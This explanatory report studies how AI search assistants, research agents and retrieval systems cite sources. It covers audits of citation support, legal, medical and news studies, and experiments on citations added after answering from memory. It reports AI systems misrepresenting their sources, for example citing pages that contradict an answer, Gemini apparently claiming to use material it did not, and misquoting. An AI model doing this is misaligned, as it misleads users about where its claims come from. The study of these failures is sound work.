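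Precision and recall are each easy to raise alone. If the system gave a citation only for its first sentence, precision would be 100% and recall 20%. If it cited every page on the web after every sentence, recall would be high and precision close to zero. Copying from the sources tends to raise precision, because a page supports its own words, but the copied words may not answer the question. For example, Bing Chat was asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, and it copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited.

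Liu and his co-authors put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Bing Chat had the highest precision (89.5%) and the lowest ratings for usefulness, while YouChat had the lowest precision (63.6%) and the highest ratings. Four engines are too few to establish a general trade-off between precision and perceived usefulness, but the raters clearly weren't giving higher ratings for better citations. The versions tested are now out of date, but later audits still use similar measures.

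### How an answer misuses a real source

Outright contradiction is the easiest failure to recognise once someone opens the source. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the study of legal research tools with retrieval, gives several examples. In one, Westlaw's AI tool stated that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money, and cited *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held the opposite.

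Other failures keep most of the source's content but overstate it. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, Czech Radio asked Copilot what NATO does. Copilot stated as fact that membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, but the page it cited was an interview in which a politician gave this as an opinion.

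An answer can mislead just as much by leaving out part of what its source says. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI described a new Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land without permission, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The decision does describe that law, but the answer left out that the court struck it down in the same decision.

Some answers repeat a source's claim but change the time, people or court it applies to. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment research by AI, quotes a report that says a British investigation into Amazon ended in February 2024, but the government page the report cites gives 3 November. An answer would change the people if it cited a trial of adults for a claim about children. In law, answers often change the court. Lexis+ AI presented the standard trial courts use to award lawyers' fees as the standard under which appeal courts may alter those awards.

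Changed quotations can be harder to notice, because readers take quotation marks to mean exact words. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article it cited, she had said "savage pay cuts", which has a similar meaning. In the EBU and BBC study, 12% of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations had significant problems with those quotations.

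A source can also be on the right topic but not contain the claim. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed account of China's exports, but many of its numbers appeared in neither of the sources it listed. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about this on GPB's website and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not.

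The hardest failure to judge is a claim that combines two sources when neither source makes it. Suppose one page reports that cycling improves heart health and another that it lowers cholesterol. Together they support a sentence that lists both benefits, but not "Cycling improves heart health by lowering cholesterol", because neither page mentions a causal link between the two. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of AI research reports, sensibly allows its judge to combine evidence from several sources but not to supply a missing premise.

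### Medical, legal and news answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called SourceCheckup. The preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), gives the program's instructions. A language model writes a question from a medical text, and the model under test answers in two or three sentences, with web addresses for every medical fact. A model then splits the answer into separate facts and looks for each one in the cited pages. The systems tested included a version of GPT-4 that searched with Bing.

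Splitting an answer into facts gives a finer result than judging whole sentences. If one of three facts in a sentence is unsupported, the whole sentence fails under Liu and colleagues' recall measure, whereas SourceCheckup can record two supported facts and one unsupported. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, summarises the finding that working links did not guarantee that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model had retrieval.

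In the legal study, Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 queries and registered them publicly before testing, so that they could not choose queries based on the results. They ran the queries on Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and on Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. The tools' hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 33%, with Westlaw at the top and the other two near the bottom. GPT-4 without search did worse than all three.

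These rates cover more than unsupported citations. The study counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement, whatever it cites, or if it is correct but cites a source that doesn't support it. One error is enough, so longer answers have more chances to be counted. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Incomplete answers, which Ask Practical Law AI gave to 62% of the queries, helped keep its rate down.

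LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read and understand the decision to notice the error.

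They also noticed that Westlaw sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect the tool suppresses citations to cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. Removing these citations would raise citation precision, but the false sentence would remain, with no citation for a reader to check.

For the news study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to the same 30 questions. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

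| | Significant problems with sourcing | Significant problems of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |

The sourcing category is broader than citation support because it includes answers with no source. That explains much of Gemini's result, since 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. In 54%, it made attributions, such as "according to CBC News", that were wrong or that nobody could verify. Each question first asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have said it was doing so without actually doing it. Ordinary users rarely make that request, so the figure could be too high for everyday use. The raters also worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism.

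The assistants' rates of sourcing problems ranged from 15% to 72%, but their rates of significant accuracy problems were all between 18% and 22%. Gemini had the highest rate of sourcing problems but was about as accurate as the others, so poor sourcing was not a good guide to false content in this comparison.

### Research agents

Research agents return long reports, some with dozens of citations. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search engines and research agents on 303 questions, with results as of 27 August 2025. More than half of the questions came from a website about public debates, and the rest came from experts in various fields.

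Their program makes two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. A tick in the first grid means that the statement cites the source, and a tick in the second means that the source supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of ticks in the first grid that also appear in the second, so it is a form of citation precision. A statement counts as unsupported only if none of the listed sources support it, including those it doesn't cite.

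| | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

GPT-5 ranked first or last on citation accuracy depending on whether it ran as a research agent or as an ordinary search assistant. How well citations support claims therefore depends heavily on the whole system, and can't be predicted from the model alone.

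Some of these numbers should be read with caution. Venkit and colleagues give Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in their table but 40.3% in their text. Perplexity's two figures are also hard to reconcile. Its reports averaged about 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, which is about six citations, of which three or four were accurate. Only about seven of the statements were relevant to the question, and the other figure implies that almost none of those had any support. Either most of the accurate citations belonged to irrelevant statements, or there was an error in the judging.

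*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested the newer models GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 as agents on unsolved biomedical questions. Almost all the citations from Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 were to records that exist, but GLM-5.1 mostly invented identifiers for clinical trials. A judge model then compared the 4,649 real citations with the claims they accompanied. It found that 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper.

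Nearly half of the citations were partly right, so precision depends on how an auditor counts them. It is 37% if partial support never counts and 84% if it always does. Liu and colleagues' rule, which counts a partial citation only when other citations support the rest of the claim, would give a figure in between. The researchers did not detect more wrong papers in answers that were otherwise poorly grounded, so readers can't use an answer's general quality to guess which citations to trust.

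Other results vary just as much. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes two further tests. In a 2025 test with 100 research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In DRACO, a 2026 test with 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% on citation quality. *Deep FinResearch Bench* reports that readers cannot verify 10% to 20% of claims from the citations. The tests differ in their questions, judges and treatment of partial support, so comparing these figures can't show whether systems have improved or declined.

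Dividing an agent's work among several models creates extra opportunities for error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines agents in which one model plans the research, others read web pages and write one-page notes, and another writes the report from the plan, the notes and a list of checked addresses. If a note leaves out that a drug trial enrolled only adults, the writing model may copy the note faithfully and still misstate the trial. The researchers therefore had human annotators compare each sentence with the material the writing model received, which helps locate the step where a mistake entered.

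### Who judges support, and how well judges agree

Judging support by hand is slow. Liu and colleagues recruited raters online and trained them, and the raters took about four minutes per answer. Three people rated each of 250 answers, and any two of them agreed more than 82% of the time. Even careful judges evidently disagree about some citations, perhaps especially over whether a paraphrase goes too far.

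Raw agreement looks better than it is, because two judges who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. In the legal study, a fourth person graded 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with them 85.4% of the time. Kappa was 0.77, which implies that the graders would have agreed on about 37% of the answers by chance. This is good agreement for difficult legal material, but it applies to the overall grade (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated) and not to individual citations.

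Most of the larger audits use a model to judge whether sources support claims. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* reports that GPT-4, the judge in SourceCheckup, agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. If both had marked 80% of the sources as supporting, they would have agreed on 68% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.63. Venkit and colleagues used a model, by default GPT-5, to make some 80,000 judgments and compared 100 of them with human labels. The correlation was 0.62, which would mean 81% agreement if the labels were yes-or-no and split evenly. GPT-5 also powered the best-scoring product in that audit, which is a reason to want a second judge.

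A judge's mistakes don't simply cancel out. Suppose a judge is right 88% of the time, both when a source supports a claim and when it doesn't. If a system's true rate of support is s, the audit will report

$$0.88\,s + 0.12\,(1-s)$$

A system with a true rate of 95% would be measured at 84%, and one with a true rate of 60% at 58%. The judge would therefore shrink a gap of 35 points to about 27, mostly by lowering the better system's score. *OpenBioRQ* used two judges. The first put wrong-paper citations at 15.9%, and the second, a version of Claude Opus, put them at 10.6%. Both ranked the three agents in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than either percentage.

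Vague instructions cause some of the disagreement between models that check citations. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) asked several models whether each cited page was relevant and whether it supported the facts. The models disagreed about relevance most often when a page was on the right topic but had the wrong facts. The instructions for relevance also mentioned supporting information, so a model could reasonably call such a page relevant or irrelevant.

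Pages that a judge can't open complicate scoring further. The same test gives a score of 0 for factual support whether the page contradicts the claim, omits it or can't settle it. Venkit and colleagues instead left out the roughly 15% of web addresses that their program failed to read. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) separately scores whether a link works, then shows its relevance judge only the first 5,000 characters of the page. Those may be enough to identify the topic of a news story but could leave out the relevant part of a long scientific paper. *CompareDR* has a separate label for insufficient material and tells its judge not to treat a page it couldn't obtain as a contradiction.

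### Supported but false, unsupported but true

Liu and his co-authors warn that they measure whether a reader can check a statement, not whether it is true. A sentence can match its source and still be false because the source is wrong, satirical or out of date. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006 that may well have been accurate when it appeared. Perplexity based a claim about left-wing families' hostility to Tesla drivers on a satirical column, without mentioning that it was satire.

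In a subtler example, the legal research tool Lexis+ AI was asked which standard courts apply to abortion restrictions. It gave the "undue burden" test and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court has overturned. But that decision describes the test as it stood in *Casey*, an earlier case that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Someone who checked only whether the cited page describes the test could accept the citation, although the answer was wrong. Magesh and colleagues therefore apply a stricter standard than whether the page matches the sentence, and require a citation to rest on law that governs the question.

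A claim can also be true when its citation doesn't support it. An agent in *Deep FinResearch Bench* correctly gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion, but the researchers could not find the page it cited, even in a web archive. The model may have learned the price in training, or read it on another page that it didn't cite. A report with many unsupported sentences therefore doesn't necessarily have many false ones. For this reason, *CompareDR* has its judge decide separately whether each claim is supported by its citation and whether it is true. The judge may use only the sources cited for that claim to check the citation, but all the evidence collected to check the fact.

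In the formula for J, checking citation support tests whether a sentence follows its page, but it does not change how often pages assert the claim when it is true (a) or when it is false (b). A system that deleted every sentence its cited page failed to support would remove misquotations, invented details and some true statements from memory, but it would keep the claim about the bird flu trial.

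## Citations to sources the system did not use

A citation can be wrong about where a sentence came from even if the cited page is real and supports the sentence. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the search returns a page with the answer, Berlin. The model may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have produced "Berlin" from memory and cited the page because the answers matched. The user sees the same answer and link either way.

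Whether the system used the page it cites matters mainly to readers who don't open the page, because they rely on the citation to mean that the answer was based on it. In the earlier invented example, the pages separated true claims from false ones well (a − b was 0.85), but the model's memory did not separate them at all.

### A causal definition

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then finds a document to cite.

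A causal claim is about what would have happened otherwise, so a tester has to change something and run the system again. Wallat and his co-authors derive two tests from their definition of a faithful citation. If the tester alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on something else. If the tester adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. A citation that fails either test is unfaithful, but passing both doesn't prove it faithful.

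A seemingly simpler test is to remove a document and see whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) does this for each retrieved document in turn, and sorts the documents by whether the answer cited them and whether removing them changed the output. In its worked example, about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, one cited document had little influence, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the output. But the score counts any change of wording as influence, and its cut-off is set so that about half of the documents normally count as influential. Faizan and Alharthi also switched the removal test off for their full run of 7,405 questions, so they report no overall rate. The test can also miss documents that the model used, because if two pages both give the answer, removing either one may change nothing.

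### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model would cite irrelevant text. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave the model questions from the Natural Questions dataset, each with five passages. They then took a short statement that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it at the end of a different passage and ran the model again.

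| Passage that received the words | How often the model then cited it for them |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% (116 of 936) |
| A document the model judged relevant but did not cite | 57% |
| A document the model cited for something else | 55% |

These rates cover only the cases in which the new answer repeated the old statement, between 63% and 70% of the total.

Adding the words "Emperor penguin" to the end of a passage doesn't make it evidence for anything about penguins, so these citations suggest that the model was matching words. But the paper's summary that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized goes too far, because the test measures how often the model cites a passage containing a planted phrase, and ordinary passages don't contain planted phrases.

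### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a comparison. They took about 500 questions from each of four collections and gave the model five fixed passages per question. They required the model to end every sentence of its answer with exactly one citation. For each cited sentence, they chose the four consecutive words with the most characters, pasted them into another passage and ran the model again.

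In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still available.

Editing a passage might change citations for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without them:

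$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites it} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites it} \mid \text{words absent})$$

In the main variant, the words go into a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. Removing them restores the original input, and the model always gives the same output for the same input, so the control rate is zero by construction. The base model's attributable rates were 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three collections use Wikipedia and RAGTruth uses other web text, so a rate from one collection is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

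The researchers had to measure the control for the variant with a random passage, because they replaced one of the five passages as well as adding words. The models they tested cited the unedited random passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases in total. The base model's attributable rates were between 2.1% and 10.8%.

The control mattered most when the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited the passage 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen only passages that the answer cited. After planting, it cited the passage somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases, a drop of 10 to 21 percentage points. The 79% to 90% alone could be mistaken for widespread post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence whose words they had planted, the attributable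 rates were 10.6% to 19.7%, although three of the four collections had too few questions for a reliable estimate.

This selection problem doesn't explain the high rates for Command R+, because Wallat and his co-authors counted only citations for the planted statement. Part of the gap between Command R+ and Qwen may come from the citation format. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it could cite a doctored passage alongside the original source, whereas Qwen had to drop one source to cite another.

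### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents. Other researchers had trained all three from one Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. The table gives attributable rates for the main variant.

| | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
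| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was reliably better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was three points worse. This is consistent with the reward, which is the same for a correct answer whichever passage the agent cites.

The design had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about seven points, which is half the base rate on Natural Questions, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2 points.

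All four models have about seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. The agents were trained to run several searches before answering, but here they couldn't search and had to answer from five passages chosen for them. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. This experiment can't rule out that an agent would cite evidence more faithfully if it chose the evidence itself.

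The planting test can also be interpreted another way, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. The prompt told the models to answer only from the passages, and the doctored passage did contain the planted words, so citing it could count as following the prompt. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this interpretation fits.

A citation that moves to another passage also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. In the Heath Ledger case, the model may well have taken his name from the passage about him and then cited the wrong passage. That citation would be unfaithful, but the answer would still have come from a retrieved source. To find out where an answer came from, a tester has to change the content of the passages.

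### Changing the fact in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran that test on six open models. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model had followed the passages if it gave the false number, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original. They set aside answers that did neither.

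Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for a model with half a billion weights to 13.3% for one with 14 billion, presumably because larger models store more facts. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of those, and in one answer it dated the first iPhone to 1967.

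These rates depend on how far the new number is from the true one. When the researchers moved dates by only two to five years, the rates for the two largest Qwen models were 4.6% and 8.5%. With shifts of 120 to 200 years, they were 16.3% and 17.6%. The test therefore partly measures how often models sensibly reject absurd dates. Editing mistakes can also inflate the rates. The researchers had first edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the right year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the rate for the 7-billion-weight model from 18.7% to 8.2%.

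The four larger models cited passages for between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same as for claims they took from the passages. For example, the passages now gave 1952 as the year of *Smokey and the Bandit*, but the model wrote 1977, which is correct, and cited three of those passages.

In ordinary use, a support check can't detect post-rationalization, because the cited page usually does support the claim. Abbas and colleagues say this is why their automated support checkers did no better than chance at picking out claims made from memory. That doesn't fully explain their result, because in their experiment the cited pages contradicted those claims and the checkers missed the contradictions. The checkers were therefore also poor at comparing numbers.

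The best signal found was how much the passages changed the model's probabilities for the disputed number. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, it picked out the claim from memory about 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is still too weak to use, because claims from memory are rare and at best only 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory.

Developers could also train models directly for faithful citation. *SelfCite* (2025) rewards a model when removing the cited sentences makes its statement much less probable, and when keeping only those sentences leaves it probable. But when Abbas and colleagues computed the removal score on their own claims, it identified the claim that came from memory in only about 59% of cases, so training on it may not do much to prevent citations to sources the system did not use.

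### How one model decides to cite

The experiments so far examined only the model's inputs and outputs. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) used activation patching to study the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied part of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured how much this changed its tendency to open a citation bracket rather than end the sentence.

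In their example, the document states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the question asks for Uganda's capital. An early part of the model processes "Uganda" in the document and passes a signal to the same word in the question, in effect marking the two as a match. The question was worded identically in both runs, yet copying the internal state at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation.

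Many components contribute to the decision to cite, and citing is easier to prevent than to produce. Disrupting one important component removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour. Strengthening a group of components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were right. Weakening others removed 9 of 13 citations that should not have been there.

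So in this model, whether it cites a source can change while the answer stays the same. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the decision to cite may run in parallel with producing the answer and depend heavily on matching names. A matching name is a reasonable sign of relevance, but a page that mentions Uganda without naming its capital could also match. Reliance on matching names would also fit the Heath Ledger case, where the planted words put the actor's name into a passage about the Joker, though that case involved a different model.

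The evidence for two separate processes is incomplete. The researchers did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't tell how much the two processes overlap. They also studied one model of modest size, mainly on single-fact questions with one document each.

### When a late citation is a check

Attaching a citation after writing the answer does not by itself show that a system is indifferent to truth. Wallat and colleagues class such citations as unfaithful by design, since the system did not use the source to write the answer. But people often work in this order. A historian may write down a date from memory and then look it up, and nobody would call her indifferent to the truth if she corrected the date when the book gave a different one.

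Searching for support after writing a sentence is a check if the system would withdraw or correct the sentence when the search fails, but not if it would keep the sentence and cite the closest page. We can quantify this with the earlier invented example, using the same values (r₁ = r₀ = 0.7, h = 0.9, a = 0.95 and b = 0.10).

| What the system does with a sentence from memory | Asserts true claims | Asserts false claims | J | Listener's confidence, starting from 50% |
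|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it whatever the search finds | 70% | 70% | 0 | 50% |
| Keeps it unless the page disagrees | 67% | 13% | 0.54 | 83% |
| Keeps it only if the page supports it | 60% | 6% | 0.54 | 90% |
| Keeps it if any one of five pages supports it | 63% | 26% | 0.37 | 71% |

The calculation assumes that the system reads pages correctly, that a relevant page disagrees with the claim if it doesn't state it, and that errors in memory and on different pages are independent. With the same numbers, the system that searched before answering had a J of 0.61, but its assertions raised the listener's confidence only to 77%. A late check can therefore make an assertion more informative than an early search does, but the system then asserts fewer true claims. A late check is also much less useful if the system looks through several pages for one that agrees.

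*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a real system of this kind. It takes a finished draft, writes questions about its claims, searches Google for each question, and has a model judge whether the evidence and the draft agree. In one of the examples that guide the system, the draft says that the nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes during sleep. An article gives about two hours, so the system changes the figure.

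This citation passes the test of altering the source, because if the article had given three hours, the corrected sentence should have too. Even a sentence that the search confirms depends to some extent on the page, because the system would have edited the sentence if the page had contradicted it. So a citation added in a later step can be faithful if that step can change the text.

*RARR* edits only when it detects a disagreement between the text and a page, so an invented detail that no page mentions stays in the text. It also rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or half of the original text, which limits careless rewriting but can also block a large correction.

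Late citation can do well by the usual measures. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared methods that cite while writing with methods that add or check citations afterwards. Human judges found that the cited evidence supported every claim in 78% of the late-citation outputs and 69% of those from methods that cite while writing. On claims from FEVER, the most advanced method that cited while writing had more accurate citations (94% against 75%) but included far fewer of the expected sources (27% against 74%). These results are a good reason not to reject late citation outright, but they don't show that the methods check anything, because a system that looks for a page that agrees with its claim will also score well on support.

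Abbas and colleagues' experiment comes closer to showing what happens when support is missing, though their models wrote answers and citations together. The edits had removed the original number from every passage, so a claim from memory had no support in the input. When the four larger models made such claims, they nearly always cited a passage for them. The 14-billion-weight Qwen model did better in 140 answers, about a quarter of its total, where it gave both the number in the passages and the one from memory, and wrote that the source looked wrong.

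In the *Smokey and the Bandit* answer, the model correctly gave the date as 1977, even though all three pages it cited gave 1952. Its citations falsely implied that those pages supported its answer. The charge of indifference fits the citations in this case much better than the date.

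## Checking tools: fact-checkers, code execution and proof checkers

Search changes what a model reads and citations give the user sources to look up, while a checker can block a claim before the user sees it. A checker's effect on J depends on how often it passes true claims and how often it passes false ones.

In the invented example from earlier, a system with search asserted 88% of true claims and 26.8% of false ones. Suppose it gains a checker that passes 95% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. The two rates become

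$$0.88 \times 0.95 \approx 0.84 \qquad\qquad 0.268 \times 0.30 \approx 0.08$$

and J rises from 0.61 to about 0.76. An assertion now moves a listener from 50% confidence to 91%, compared with 77% before.

If a system asserts true claims at rate A and false claims at rate B, and the checker passes them at rates t and u, the change in J is

$$\Delta J = (1-u)\,B - (1-t)\,A$$

A checker therefore raises J only if it lowers the rate of false assertions more than the rate of true ones. If a system already asserts 90% of true claims and only 3% of false ones, the same checker would lower its J slightly, from 0.87 to about 0.85, because there are few false assertions to block. A listener's confidence in the system's remaining assertions would still rise from 97% to 99%. Whether the checker is worth using depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

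Some systems release the answer anyway and attach a warning to claims that fail the check. This leaves J at 0.61, since the system still makes every assertion. But in the example, a reader should be 91% confident in a claim without a warning and 19% confident in a claim with one. The warning gives readers as much information as a block would, but only if they notice it and take it seriously.

### Fact-checkers that search

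A search-based fact-checker judges each claim in a finished answer. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *FActScore*. They split biographies written by language models into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and measured the share that Wikipedia supports. Human annotators put this share at 58% for ChatGPT. An automated version, which retrieved Wikipedia passages and had a model judge each fact, came within two percentage points of the human scores.

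That small error is in the total, and individual verdicts can be wrong much more often. If a program checks a hundred statements, wrongly failing ten true ones and wrongly passing ten false ones, its total is exactly right although a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. Such a program can rank models well, but as a checker it would block true statements and let false ones through.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, used Google instead of Wikipedia to check facts. Their program, SAFE, splits an answer into facts and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. It then drops facts that are irrelevant to the question, runs several searches on each of the others and decides whether the results support it. SAFE's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged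 SAFE right in 76.

If SAFE and the annotators were both right whenever they agreed, SAFE's error rate would be about 7% (24% of the 28% on which they disagreed). This estimate is optimistic, because both could mark a widely repeated mistake as true. OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers about as often as SAFE agreed with its annotators. Neither agreement rate can be used to calculate J, which requires separate pass rates for true and false claims.

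Splitting can lose part of what a sentence claims. In the earlier example about cycling and cholesterol, the checker could pass both halves of the sentence without testing the causal link between them. Splitting can also detach a pronoun from its noun. If "it was their fourth title" reaches the search engine without the team's name, the search may confirm it for the wrong team. SAFE's rewriting step is meant to prevent this, but a model does the rewriting and can pick the wrong team.

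A checker also needs a rule for claims the search finds nothing about. Passing them lets through false claims about obscure subjects, but blocking them also removes true details that nobody has put online. Checking whether a reference exists raises the same problem for works that no index lists.

### Code and calculators

Some claims need no sources because a computer can work out the answer. The model writes a formula or a short program, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back into the model's input. The philosopher Sarah Fisher gives Wolfram Alpha as an example of such a service. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". One line of code would have counted them correctly, whatever the training text contained.

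*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) measured what running code adds. The researchers gave school-level math word problems to Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. It solved about 66% of them when it reasoned in words and did the arithmetic itself, and 72% when it wrote a program for an interpreter to run. When the researchers replaced the numbers with much larger ones, accuracy fell to little more than 20% without the interpreter, but only to about 61% with it. The problems still required the same reasoning, so most of the drop without the interpreter probably came from arithmetic errors. Codex is long obsolete, but the experiment isolates the interpreter's contribution unusually well.

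A calculator can correctly evaluate a formula that is wrong for the problem. Suppose a shop raises a price of £100 by 20% and then cuts it by 20%. A model that sends 100 + 20 − 20 gets back 100, but the right formula is 100 × 1.2 × 0.8, which gives £96. The letter count can go wrong in the same way, because a program that looks for a lowercase "d" in "DEEPSEEK" will correctly report that there are none.

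Code execution removes a model's errors in calculation, but not its errors in translating the question into code or any errors in the data. If a model computes a country's debt per person from an outdated population figure, for example, the division will be exact but the answer will be wrong. When the program itself is the answer, the usual check is to run it on test cases, which catches only mistakes that affect those cases.

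### Proof checkers and the 722 manuscripts

A proof checker tests a whole argument. Lean, currently the best known, is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs as code. A small program at its core checks that every step follows from the axioms, the rules of logic and results already proved. To leave a gap in a proof, the writer has to fill it with the placeholder word "sorry", which is easy to search for. A false formal statement can pass only if the core has a bug or someone has added a bad axiom, so u is practically zero.

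The rate for true statements, t, can be much lower, because a proof can be rejected even when the theorem is true and the reasoning is good. *LeanPRM* (2026) examined proofs that had failed a check of this kind. In 35.8% of them, the first failure came from translating the mathematics into Lean's language. In an audit of 30 flagged steps for each type of translation failure, between 77% and 93% of the steps were judged sound, depending on the type.

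OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, and how far readers can trust them depends heavily on whether anyone has run such a check. An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and include claimed solutions to many famous problems. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites the repository's own figure that roughly 42% of the main results have Lean formalisations.

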